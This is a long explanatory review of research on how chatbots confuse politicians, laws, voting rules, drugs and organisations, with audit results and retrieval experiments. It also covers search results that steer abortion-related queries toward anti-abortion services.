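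Models can also list candidates under the wrong party. When AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat for candidates of the Swiss FDP, a liberal party, from every canton, it named Martin Candinas for Graubünden. Candinas is a politician from that canton, but he belongs to a different party, the Centre. The same answer wrongly said the FDP had no candidates in several cantons. When asked for the most important candidates of another party, the SVP, Bing Chat listed only people from Aargau, the first canton in alphabetical order. That answer was incomplete, but it didn't confuse people or parties.

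In a reply included in AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*, which came out shortly before the elections, Microsoft said that it had made significant improvements and corrected some of the answers. It also recommended a more precise setting and encouraged users to check the linked sources. When the researchers tried again in November 2023, answers about poll figures and one prominent scandal had improved, but Bing Chat was still mismatching Swiss candidates, parties and cantons. The answer with Candinas comes from this second round. Correcting individual answers evidently did little to improve answers about the thousands of other candidates.

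### What the audits leave out

The audits were designed to measure whether voters and news readers get reliable information. For that purpose, it matters little whether a wrong name belongs to a predecessor, a namesake or nobody, so the ratings rarely show which entity replaced which. The EBU's journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on criteria such as accuracy and sourcing. An answer naming Francis as pope could get the same accuracy rating as one with a wrong death toll.

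The 2023 audit of Bing Chat came closer to measuring mix-ups by separating plausible but inaccurate information from made-up answers that matched no real event or statistic. Mix-ups should mostly fall into the first group, but so would a wrong poll figure or election date.

A newer audit has a separate category for outdated answers. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models about voting procedures and classified the answers as accurate, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For questions about people, the "outdated" category would catch many answers that name a predecessor instead of the current officeholder, but an answer that names a candidate from the wrong district would still be classified only as "inaccurate".

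They also asked each question only once per model and language, and they warn that the answers could differ on another run. In the Hesse results, Bing Chat named Bouffier on 21 August 2023 and the right candidates on 24 August, so the result of a single test would have depended on the day.

The audits also can't show whether fame or politics causes the swaps. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics noticed that Bing Chat often listed former officeholders or the best-known politicians, and they argue that chatbots tend to name famous politicians because the models work with probabilities. But they didn't measure fame, which is hard to separate from having held the office before. Bouffier was the previous candidate, but he had also been premier of Hesse for almost twelve years, so his name was probably much more familiar than Rhein's.

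These audits also lack matched controls from outside politics, such as company bosses, football coaches or university presidents who changed jobs at the same time as the politicians. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, where outdated or conflicting information was most likely. A high error rate there could come from the rule changes as easily as from the controversy.

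Some of the missing information can be recovered. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published their questions and labels. They classified 1,374 of Bing Chat's answers and found factual errors in about 30%. Someone could check each wrong name in those roughly 420 answers against the candidate lists for the previous election, the other parties and the neighbouring cantons. This would show how often one chatbot substituted one person for another in 2023, and whom it named instead. A comparison with people outside politics would need new questions.

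## Do models mix up laws, policies and voting rules?

Laws and policies are easy to confuse. Some have nearly identical names. DACA, a US programme that shields some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation, differs by one letter from DAPA, a programme for immigrant parents that the courts blocked before it began. Legislatures also amend and replace laws, so the rules that apply to the same facts can depend on the date. And many places regulate the same subject separately. Every US state sets income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so questions about the limit for pregnant women may differ only in the name of the state. Knowledge overshadowing is most likely in questions like these, which share most of their wording and differ only in a short part.

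A model can make errors about a law without confusing it with another one. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini described the right law on disposable vapes but misreported changes to it.

### Voter ID in Scotland

On 27 March 2026, about six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. Demos asked each service 75 questions about three constituencies and published the results in May. Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, gives error rates of 9% for Grok, 22% for Gemini, 46% for ChatGPT and 56% for Replika.

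Most of the examples are invented or outdated claims rather than swaps. The services made up a candidate and two scandals, and one answer named the right people but said a fraud investigation into them was still open when it had already cleared them.

The advice on voter ID is a better candidate for a mix-up. Voters were wrongly told that they needed ID for a Scottish Parliament election. The same people do need it for UK Parliament elections, as the House of Commons Library's *Showing ID when voting* explains. The claim isn't an old Scottish rule either, because the ID requirement dates from the Elections Act 2022 and the Electoral Commission's *Voter ID guide* (2024) already listed Scottish Parliament elections as exempt.

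This looks like a property transfer, most likely from UK general elections. Within Scotland, voters need ID only for UK Parliament elections and the related by-elections and recall petitions. The source could also be local elections in England or Northern Ireland Assembly elections, which require ID too. The published summaries don't give the wording of the answers or the number that contained this mistake, so there is no substitution rate.

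The two rules often appear together. South Lanarkshire Council's *Registering and voting* explains the ID rule under a heading about UK Parliament elections and states in a single sentence that the rule doesn't apply to Scottish elections. A model that missed that sentence would give this false advice.

### An appeal to the wrong authority

*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, an older audit from Democracy Reporting International, contains a clearer case because the researchers found the source of the error. They asked chatbots five questions about the 2024 European Parliament elections in each of ten languages. Microsoft's Copilot gave a specific answer to 30 of the 50 questions, and 11 of those answers were partly or completely wrong.

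One German question asked how to challenge the results of the European Parliament election. Copilot named the wrong authority and the wrong deadline, drawing on an article about challenging staff representative elections in German companies. Assuming Copilot copied the article correctly, its answer was true of those workplace elections, which makes this a substitution. Fame is an unlikely cause, since far more people have heard of the European Parliament than of the rules for contesting a staff election. A more likely cause is that the two procedures share much of their vocabulary.

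A model can also cite a wrong source without answering about the wrong subject. In the audit, ChatGPT-4 linked to a UK voter registration site when asked about registering in Ireland, but the researchers criticized the answer itself as incomplete.

In other cases, it is unclear which rule the chatbot used. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading and could keep voters* describes a 2024 test in which four of five chatbots said that voters in Nevada had to register weeks before election day. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019. The chatbots may have swapped in another state's current rule, or they may have given Nevada's old rule, which would not be a swap.

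### Another state's number

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of substitution. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the Medicaid income limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 153 limits in all. The limits were percentages of the federal poverty level. The models had no web search and used little or no reasoning.

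Feng asked each question twice and counted a substitution only if both answers gave the same wrong number and that number was another state's current limit. Before attributing the number to another state, Feng checked whether it could be explained more simply as an earlier limit in the state asked about, that state's limit under a different reporting convention (states' figures can include or leave out a standard allowance of five percentage points), or a common federal threshold.

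For parents in Oklahoma, Claude gave a limit of 41%. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Feng didn't count the answer as a mix-up. For Indiana, Claude gave 218%, which is Kentucky's limit and matches no Indiana figure from 2018 onwards, so Feng counted it as one.

The number of substitutions fell sharply as the checks became stricter:

| Wrong answers excluded from the count | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
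|---|---|---|
| None, if the number is another state's limit | 37 | 47 |
| Those matching the state's own limit under the other convention or in three earlier editions of the data | 16 | 32 |
| Those matching the state's own limit in any edition since 2018 (main result) | 10 | 25 |
| Those matching any figure in the state's own records | 8 | 15 |

In the main result, Claude substituted the wrong law, policy or voting rule in 6.5% of items, and GPT did so in 16.3%. Without the checks, most of the answers counted as swaps for Claude would have been ones that gave the right state's own figures. Counting every answer that matches a substitute as a swap is likely to cause the same mistake.

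Some of the matches in the main figures may be coincidences. GPT repeated 40 wrong numbers that matched neither the state's own limits nor a federal threshold, and 25 of them were another state's limit. But each of the three quantities has 30 to 36 different values across the country, and Feng accepted a match under either convention, so as many as 72 numbers could count as another state's limit. A model guessing within a plausible range would often hit one.

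Feng also tested whether limits that a model gave correctly for their own state appeared unusually often in its answers about other states. They didn't for either model, but only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared, which is too few to rule out the effect. The study therefore shows that some swaps recur on a second try, but not that swaps happen more often than chance would produce. It provides no evidence about political salience either, because all three quantities come from the same politically disputed programme.

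### Old law and new law

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. Courts still generally apply the older statutes to events before then. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of real civil cases and asked which provisions governed each case. They took the correct answers from the courts' judgments.

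All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. In 69% to 94% of their errors, depending on the model, they cited the Civil Code where an older statute applied. The reverse error never exceeded 14%. Wrongly citing the Civil Code counts as a substitution, even though the questions named no statute, because the answer would generally be right if the question were about which law would govern the same facts today.

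When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or its predecessor, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time, so their errors on older cases weren't simply due to a lack of information about the older law. A hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on those cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

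Models tended to make the opposite error with politicians, naming the previous officeholder. One possible reason for the difference is that people asking about the law usually mean the current law, so models learn to answer about that. Another is that the Civil Code appears more often in the training text than the statutes it replaced. Huang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

Amendments to a single law are a different matter. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote questions whose answers depend on which version of a German provision was in force. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 it would have needed a handwritten signature. Relying on memory alone, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of 115 such questions and fully applied the right version on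 only 14%. (Many questions have a yes-or-no outcome, so a model can be right by luck.)

If a model answers that a signature is required, its answer is outdated but about the right law, so it isn't a substitution. The error is just as harmful to a tenant who loses a home because of it.

### Whose law applies?

Models can often state a jurisdiction's law correctly when asked about it alone. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal problems that have different answers in China, California and Germany, such as whether a 16-year-old's online purchase is binding. On multiple-choice questions about one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was right 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3%. When the models had to match all three jurisdictions to conclusions from a list, GPT-5.6's score fell to 43.7% and Claude's to 86.9%.

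The scores for each jurisdiction suggest that the models weren't swapping one country's law for another's. Swapping two countries' laws would have left the third right, but the scores imply that GPT-5.6 got all three wrong on at least three-quarters of the questions it failed. When Claude failed, it usually got two of the three right, whereas a swap would have made two wrong. The lists also included conclusions that were wrong for every jurisdiction, so a wrong match wasn't necessarily another country's law. Some of the errors may come from the task's unusual format.

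There is also direct evidence against a drift toward the better-known law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which articles covered various matters in the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which is widely discussed online, and in Saudi Arabia's much less known equivalent. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR but only 7% to 40% of the time on the Saudi law.

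Alrajeh found no GDPR article numbers in 15 answers about Saudi law, even though the questions concerned rights that have a well-known GDPR article and no Saudi one. The models instead cited other articles of the Saudi law, often ones close to the right number. This is evidence against the idea that models mistake a law for a more famous one, but the instructions may have helped prevent such errors, since they told the models to use only the articles of the law in the question.

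The models sometimes confused the Saudi law with the regulations that implement it. In six of nine answers, they cited an article of the law as the source of a deadline that appears only in the regulations. This fits the definition of a property transfer, but the wording of the questions encouraged the error, because they asked which article of the law set the deadline.

When a question doesn't mention a place, the model has to assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 questions in English and Chinese about subjects such as tax and unemployment insurance. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules for 74.5% of the English questions and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. A Canadian who asks in English about income tax could easily receive American advice. The Open University found the same problem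 in early chatbots, which often answered questions from its British law clinic with American law without labelling it as American. These errors can do as much harm as a swap, but the questions, like those about "Boeing", were ambiguous.

Even when the question names the place, legal researchers rarely record which place's law a wrong answer describes. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three models from late 2024 about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and found that error rates varied with the city. In one answer about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney, the model cited a section as allowing a court to issue an arrest warrant, but the section is about offenders challenging the loss of their parole. The model's description may well be true of a different Australian law, but the researchers recorded only a "major hallucination". *LEXam* (2025),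 a test built from law exams, puts references to incorrect laws in the same category as references to laws that don't exist.

### What "abortion ban" means to a chatbot

Swaps are likely with abortion law because it differs between states, has changed repeatedly since 2022, and is described in the same few terms in nearly every article. But the main evidence of confusion is an observation by campaigners. Amy Merrill, co-founder of Plan C Pills, a group that provides information on abortion pills, told Salon that some AI tools take "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that no abortion is available there in any form. People in states with bans still receive pills by post.

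This is a broadened category. The answer is still about Texas, but it stretches a ban to cover every way of getting an abortion. It also has no obvious substitute, because another campaigner told Salon that people receive pills by post in every state. If so, the claim is false of all of them. (Whether an abortion is available is also a separate question from whether it is legal, and a chatbot that says abortion is illegal in Texas hasn't made this mistake.)

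Louisiana prohibits in-person abortion care at every stage of pregnancy, while Georgia allows it until about six weeks. A chatbot that gave Georgia's limit when asked about Louisiana would be making a clean swap, because the rule is real but belongs to another state. Someone in Louisiana who relied on that answer could miss the few weeks in which they could still travel to Georgia for an abortion.

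Salon gives no prompts, model names or counts for the "ban" reading, so readers can't tell how common it is. The more rigorous legal studies cover income limits, contracts, tenancies and data protection. None of them compares a contested policy with an uncontested one or tests pairs with nearly identical names, such as DACA and DAPA.

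## Does searching the web prevent swaps or cause them?

Search should fix outdated answers, but it can also bring in an entity unrelated to the question. If a model's training text ended before Friedrich Merz became German chancellor, a recent news article would supply the right name. But Copilot's wrong advice on contesting a European election came from a web page about staff elections.

### How a neighbour's page can come first

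When a chatbot searches the web, it first turns the user's question into a search query. A program called a *retriever* then scores the pages or short passages in a collection by how well they match the query, and the model writes its answer from the few with the highest scores.

*Sparse* retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the query, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. *Dense* retrievers use a language model to turn the query and each passage into vectors, then score the passage by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. A dense retriever can match "doctor" with "physician", which a sparse one can't, but it can also score pages about two similar drugs almost equally.

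Suppose someone asks, "Up to how many weeks of pregnancy can you take levonorgestrel?" The right page would explain that the drug has no effect on an existing pregnancy. Here are invented vectors with only three numbers each (real ones have hundreds or thousands, without neat labels):

| | Emergency contraception | Weeks of pregnancy | Taking a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
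| Page about levonorgestrel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Page about mifepristone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The levonorgestrel page scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The mifepristone page scores 0.03 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.95 and ranks first, because most of the question is about weeks of pregnancy. If the model then answers "up to ten weeks", that is a property transfer.

Word matching would probably avoid this. Suppose "levonorgestrel" is worth 6 points, "pregnancy" 2 and "weeks" 1. A levonorgestrel page containing "levonorgestrel" and "pregnancy" scores 8, and a mifepristone page containing "pregnancy" and "weeks" scores 3. But a levonorgestrel page that names the drug only as "Plan B" would lose to the mifepristone page if "pregnancy" were its only match, because it would score 2.

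### Rare names and shared names

Early dense retrievers did have this weakness. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, wrote simple questions of 24 types about entities in Wikipedia and compared BM25 with DPR, a leading dense retriever at the time. The scores show how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages:

| | DPR (dense) | BM25 (sparse) |
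|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, an existing test | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| Simple entity questions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [person] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [person]'s child?" | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 depended less on how common the entity was. Extra training on birthplace questions raised DPR's score on them to 73.9%, even for names it had not seen in training. But similar training lowered its score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

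Combining the two methods worked better. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), a retriever that combined DPR with a second dense model trained to imitate word matching found the answer to 73.6% of these questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25 and 56.6% for DPR alone. These averages weight the question types differently from the averages in the table. The 2021 figures for DPR are therefore a poor guide to current search engines, which can combine many signals.

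Word matching is much less useful when two entities share a name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called AmbER, built from groups of Wikipedia entities with the same name. For the question of what instrument Abe Lincoln plays, a retriever called BLINK ranked the president first, his assassin John Wilkes Booth second, and the trombonist Abe Lincoln sixth.

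They measured how often a page about a namesake outranked the right page. These are the results for questions about people:

| | Most popular person with the name | Less popular people with the name |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (sparse) | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (dense) | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (identifies the entity first) | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (identifies the entity first) | 3.7% | 28.7% |

TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, did worst by far. The retrievers favoured the more famous namesake more strongly when the gap in popularity was wider. A name can't distinguish between two Abe Lincolns, and Chen and colleagues suggest that popular people may have an advantage because their pages are longer. People who tried about 120 of the test's questions almost always picked the right page, so the questions contained enough information to identify it.

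The two experiments suggest different risks for contested entities. A sparse retriever should easily separate DACA from DAPA, because it treats them as unrelated words, but it could confuse a candidate for Saxony's parliament with a better-known professor of the same name. A purely dense retriever might have trouble with both pairs.

A page about the wrong namesake doesn't always lead to a swap, though. Chen and colleagues asked only about properties unique to one person in each group, and the president's page probably doesn't mention an instrument that a model could copy. But the pages of two candidates with the same name would both give a party and a home town, so a model could easily copy the wrong one.

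### Retrievers that already expect an answer

Dense retrievers are built on language models, so they have some factual memory of their own. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this memory affects which passages come first. They wrote pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. One passage had the answer recorded in a database of facts, and the other had an alternative of the same type, such as a different city. They then measured how strongly the retriever's underlying model expected the recorded answer:

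x = log p(recorded answer) − log p(alternative)

Both passages address the query equally well, so x shouldn't affect their scores. But in all eight retrievers, the score advantage of the passage with the recorded answer tended to grow with x. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so x accounted for about 4% to 27% of the variation in the score difference.

A harder test used passages that contained the expected answer but were about the wrong relation. For a question about George Washington's siblings, for example, the passage might mention the expected sibling but be about something other than their being siblings. The correlations were weaker (0.13 to 0.30) but still positive, so a strongly expected answer can partly make up for a passage that doesn't address the question.

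This might help explain why Bing Chat kept naming Volker Bouffier as a candidate in Hesse even though the correct name was online. A retriever that had learned to associate Bouffier with Hesse would score pages mentioning him higher, and a model that had learned the same association would be unlikely to correct the error. Search would then be a weaker check on the model's memory than it seems, because both could be biased towards the same outdated answer.

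Avigad and colleagues also suggest that the bias could bring up outdated facts, but they didn't test facts that had changed. Their passages were single sentences from templates, and they used only cases where the retriever already favoured the recorded answer. They expect the bias to grow as the underlying models learn more. Their results don't clearly support this, since the larger of two Qwen3 retrievers had about the same correlations as the smaller one (0.47 against 0.52 in the main test, and 0.29 against 0.28 in the harder one).

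### What the model does with the page

Models make far fewer mistakes when they have the right page. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions from a given text, then tested it on names shared by films, songs, companies and other things. With the right page, it scored 85.1 out of 100 for the most popular entity and 81.8 for the others. With 20 pages found by the retriever DPR, it scored 31.3 and 20.4. They conclude that the bias toward popular entities came from the retrievers, not from the model that read the pages.

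Newer models also do better when given the right text, as in Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of scientists. But they can still misreport it, as ChatGPT did when it attributed Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky.

So search can reduce or increase the substitution rate, depending on how often the model would have been wrong without it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that search finds the right page 90% of the time and a neighbour's page 10% of the time. The model makes a swap in 2% of its answers when it has the right page and in 60% when it has the neighbour's. The overall rate is

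0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

Search prevents most swaps if the model would mix up an obscure candidate 30% of the time from memory, but it nearly quadruples the rate if the model would mix up a famous drug only 2% of the time. This difference is probably smaller in practice, because retrievers also find famous entities more reliably.

Searching also helps more when a fact has changed since the training text ended. If an office has changed hands since then, the model's memory of who holds it is certain to be wrong, so even an unreliable search is an improvement. A drug's half-life doesn't change, so a search has less to correct.

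### The "abortion pill reversal" hotline

In some cases the neighbour's page comes from an organisation that wants to reach the people asking the question. The clearest example is the "abortion pill reversal" helpline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation. In "reversal", a patient who has taken mifepristone takes progesterone to try to continue the pregnancy. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025) cites a 2023 review which found, mostly from poor-quality data, that progesterone did not significantly raise the share of pregnancies that continued. Researchers stopped a 2020 trial after three participants had haemorrhages and went to hospital by ambulance.

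In August 2025, the group asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, Meta AI and Google's AI Mode two questions: "Can I reverse the effects of an abortion pill?" and "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?" Seven of the ten answers gave the helpline's number, and two of those also gave another number. The other three gave no number.

Some answers mentioned that the treatment was controversial. Google's answer gave one caution in nearly 300 words and then recommended the helpline as a way to reach a healthcare professional. Only one of the ten answers, from Grok, mentioned that a pregnancy may continue after mifepristone without further treatment.

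The wording of the questions explains part of the result, because "reverse" is the campaigners' term and a search for it will find the organisation that promotes it. But ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave the number in reply to the second question, which doesn't use the word.

Campaign for Accountability calls itself a nonpartisan watchdog, but its report argues strongly against the anti-abortion movement. The counts are easy to check, though the group asked each service each question only once. Its explanation is less certain. It blames the volume of anti-abortion web pages, and estimates that more than 500 centres promote the treatment online, but it didn't test this explanation or separate what the models found by searching from what they had learned in training.

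Most of these answers describe a real helpline and a real (if unproven) treatment, so they aren't swaps, but they leave out who runs the helpline and what the evidence shows. Meta AI's answer, however, attached the helpline's number to a "National Association of Abortion Reversal", which doesn't exist. This resembles the cases where models gave fictitious drugs the properties of real ones, except that the user hadn't asked about any such association.

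### Crisis pregnancy centres in place of clinics

An answer that sends someone looking for an abortion clinic to a *crisis pregnancy centre* fits the two-part test more closely. These centres are non-profit organisations that oppose abortion, and Texas has 143 of them, according to UC San Diego. An answer that presents a centre as a place to get an abortion is a name swap, because the centre would be a correct answer to a closely related question, such as where to get pregnancy counselling. It is not a swap if the answer openly lists the centre as an anti-abortion service.

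Rebecca Nall, who founded a site that helps people find abortion providers, told Salon that language models recommend crisis pregnancy centres in states with restrictive laws. Salon gives no examples or counts, so it isn't clear how many of these recommendations misdescribed the centres.

A team of journalists collected better evidence in Europe. They invented three women with unwanted pregnancies: a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old on probation in a new job and a 36-year-old with two children (Chernobylskaya, 2026, *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert*). Posing as each woman, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude seven questions in German, English and Italian, for a total of 36 conversations between February and April 2026. The questions covered methods, pain, fertility and costs, and three asked about other women's experiences.

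All four chatbots promoted information from an anti-abortion counselling service, according to openDemocracy's newsletter *AI, Abortions and India’s Cockroach Party* (2026), which summarises the investigation. Dotto's *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* (2026) describes a ChatGPT reply to the 16-year-old that combined material from medical clinics, activist groups and an anti-abortion service as if all were equally reliable.

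AlgorithmWatch published figures that seem to come from the same conversations. Moore (2026) reports in *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women* that at least a quarter of the queries produced a link to an anti-abortion site. Profemina, a counselling service with ties to Heartbeat International, appeared in about 17% of the responses. Questions about women's experiences had the worst results. This would make sense if the available pages were partly at fault, since campaigners have more reason than hospitals to publish personal stories.

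The German conversations contain the closest thing to a documented swap. A woman in Germany who wants an abortion generally needs a certificate from a counselling centre and must then wait three days. Caritas, the Catholic Church's welfare organisation, stopped issuing these certificates in 2002. Yet in 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed Caritas alongside organisations that do issue them, such as Pro Familia. In six, they called Caritas a "recognised" counselling centre.

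If a chatbot said that Caritas issues the certificate, it would be attributing a property of Pro Familia to Caritas. Listing the two together only implies this, and Caritas does offer pregnancy counselling, so a strict checker might not count these answers as property transfers. The harm could be the same, because a woman who goes to Caritas first may lose days before an appointment where she can get the certificate.

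### When the substitute aims for the same words

Crisis pregnancy centres compete for the searches of people who want an abortion, whereas the article on staff elections that misled Copilot was presumably never meant for voters. Michigan Public (2023) describes a study of 188 centres that bought Google ads over two years. The centres spent an estimated $10.2 million and targeted more than 15,000 queries related to abortion. On 38% of their sites, the homepage didn't state that they don't provide abortions.

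That omission makes the swap hard to prevent. A retriever that matches words will find such a page for a query about abortion clinics, and even a careful reading of the page won't give the model a reason to rule the centre out. The page may even claim the property that the centre lacks. Campaign for Accountability describes a Massachusetts centre that advertised itself as a "medical clinic" able to locate an embryo or fetus. A woman sued it after it failed to detect her ectopic pregnancy. A chatbot that relied on that site could have misled its users even if it read the site correctly, much as other chatbots copied errors from AI-written voter guides.

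Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. Fortune (2022) reported that one in ten Google searches about abortion in 13 US states led to anti-abortion centres, and that about 37% of Google Maps results presented them as abortion clinics. But a list of search results lets the user compare several sites, while a chatbot may merge them into one answer.

Some evidence suggests that changing web pages changes the answers. Nall's group and its allies have been rewriting their websites with language models in mind, and Nall told Salon that the answers have since improved. This is a campaigner's impression, and the models changed over the same period. Amnesty International UK, which supports abortion rights, attributes the misinformation in AI answers to a deliberate strategy by abortion opponents. Search also leads people to actual providers, and Nall's site and Plan C Pills both report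 visitors arriving from ChatGPT.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), which opposes abortion, objected that chatbots answering a question about crisis pregnancy centres relied on Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, or recommended it. ChatGPT warned that the centres may give misleading information and suggested Planned Parenthood or a doctor. That isn't a swap, because ChatGPT openly offered Planned Parenthood as an alternative and didn't describe it as a crisis pregnancy centre.

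Which organisations a chatbot should recommend is a political dispute. In October 2026, InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reported that 68 members of the European Parliament had questioned the European Commission about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion resources, and that the legal group ADF spoke of censorship. Whichever organisations it lists, a chatbot could still state the facts about a particular centre, such as whether it performs abortions or issues the German certificate.

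## Does political salience drive the swaps?

Suppose a court restricts mifepristone. Within days, hundreds of articles mention it alongside misoprostol, levonorgestrel (Plan B), and the judges and senators involved. Both sides use many of the same words about these drugs, such as "ban", "safety" and "pregnancy". A model trained on this text could learn similar vectors for the drugs' names, because a name's vector depends on the contexts in which it appears. When someone later asks about levonorgestrel, the model might give a fact about mifepristone.

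Even at its strongest, the salience hypothesis leaves open what the dispute itself contributes. The dispute might have only an indirect effect, by making two entities appear together more often. Models would then be just as likely to swap an uncontested pair that appeared together as often. The dispute might also have a direct effect, for instance because political articles repeat a drug's name without describing what it does. Only a direct effect would remain after researchers matched contested and uncontested pairs for frequency and co-occurrence.

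### From shared contexts to similar vectors

There is good evidence that shared contexts produce similar vectors, though it comes from very small networks. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to compress and then reconstruct lists of words that appeared together in passages of text. The vocabulary had 10,000 words and each compressed list had as few as 200 numbers, so the words had to share them. Words that appeared in the same passages ended up with similar vectors. These clusters weakened when the compressed lists had 800 numbers, but returned when the researchers penalised large weights, as developers of language models usually do.

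To decide whether a word was in the passage, the network calculates a score:

score of word i = |w<sub>i</sub>|² f<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>) f<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the word's vector, f<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the passage contains the word and 0 if not, and b<sub>i</sub> is a constant. Negative scores become zero. The middle term raises a word's score when the passage contains related words, so "December" raises the score of "Christmas". This usually helps, but it can also produce a false match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product of the vectors is 0.4 for mifepristone and levonorgestrel and 0.3 for mifepristone and "pregnancy", and that the constant is −0.3. A passage that contains levonorgestrel and "pregnancy" but not mifepristone then gives mifepristone a score of 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4.

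According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network with enough room keeps the vectors for related features fully separate. With less room it places them close together, and with less still it merges them. If language models work the same way, larger ones should merge fewer entities. But close vectors don't guarantee a swap. Sakata and colleagues found that overlap between vectors poorly predicted which entities Llama 2 13B mixed up.

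The premise that both camps use the same vocabulary is weaker, because they often have rival terms for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, switching from one camp's term to the other's moved the open models' answers by an average of 0.88 points on the study's stance scale. Different labels might even help a model distinguish two entities.

When opposing camps do share words, models can misread them. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined models that used what members of the European Parliament said in debates to predict how they had voted. The models treated "national sovereignty" as a sign of a vote against and "human rights" as a sign of a vote in favour, even when the speaker was using the phrase to argue the opposite. They also often predicted that right-wing critics of a proposal would support it, because centrist and left-wing members tend to criticise proposals they want to improve.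 These errors resemble giving one politician another's vote, but they don't involve a particular substitute, because there are only two main ways to vote and a wrong prediction matches many other members.

### Political text in open training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label samples from six training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma 3, the main training text of the open model OLMo 3, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Across the four sets used in the earlier stages of training, left- and right-leaning documents together averaged 5.4%. The share of text that mentions contested entities could be much larger, because an even-handed report on a mifepristone lawsuit would count as neutral.

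Left- and right-leaning documents often covered the same subjects, including the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. But legal issues around abortion were more typical of right-leaning documents, while the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities were more typical of left-leaning ones. So the idea that both camps discuss the same entities fits some disputes better than others.

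Training text seems to influence which side a model takes. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the training sets and those of the models. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) searched five training sets for documents on 32 disputed US Supreme Court cases. The leanings of two OLMo models correlated with those of the documents in Dolma, their own training set (0.57 and 0.63). These correlations can't prove that the text caused the leanings, and neither study checked whether the models mixed up the cases or policies.

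The salience hypothesis depends on how often contested entities appear together, and nobody seems to have published that count for Dolma, though the tools to make it exist. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) built an index of Dolma's 11 terabytes that can count 100 entities in 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a smaller training set of 3.6 billion tokens, with about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities already marked.

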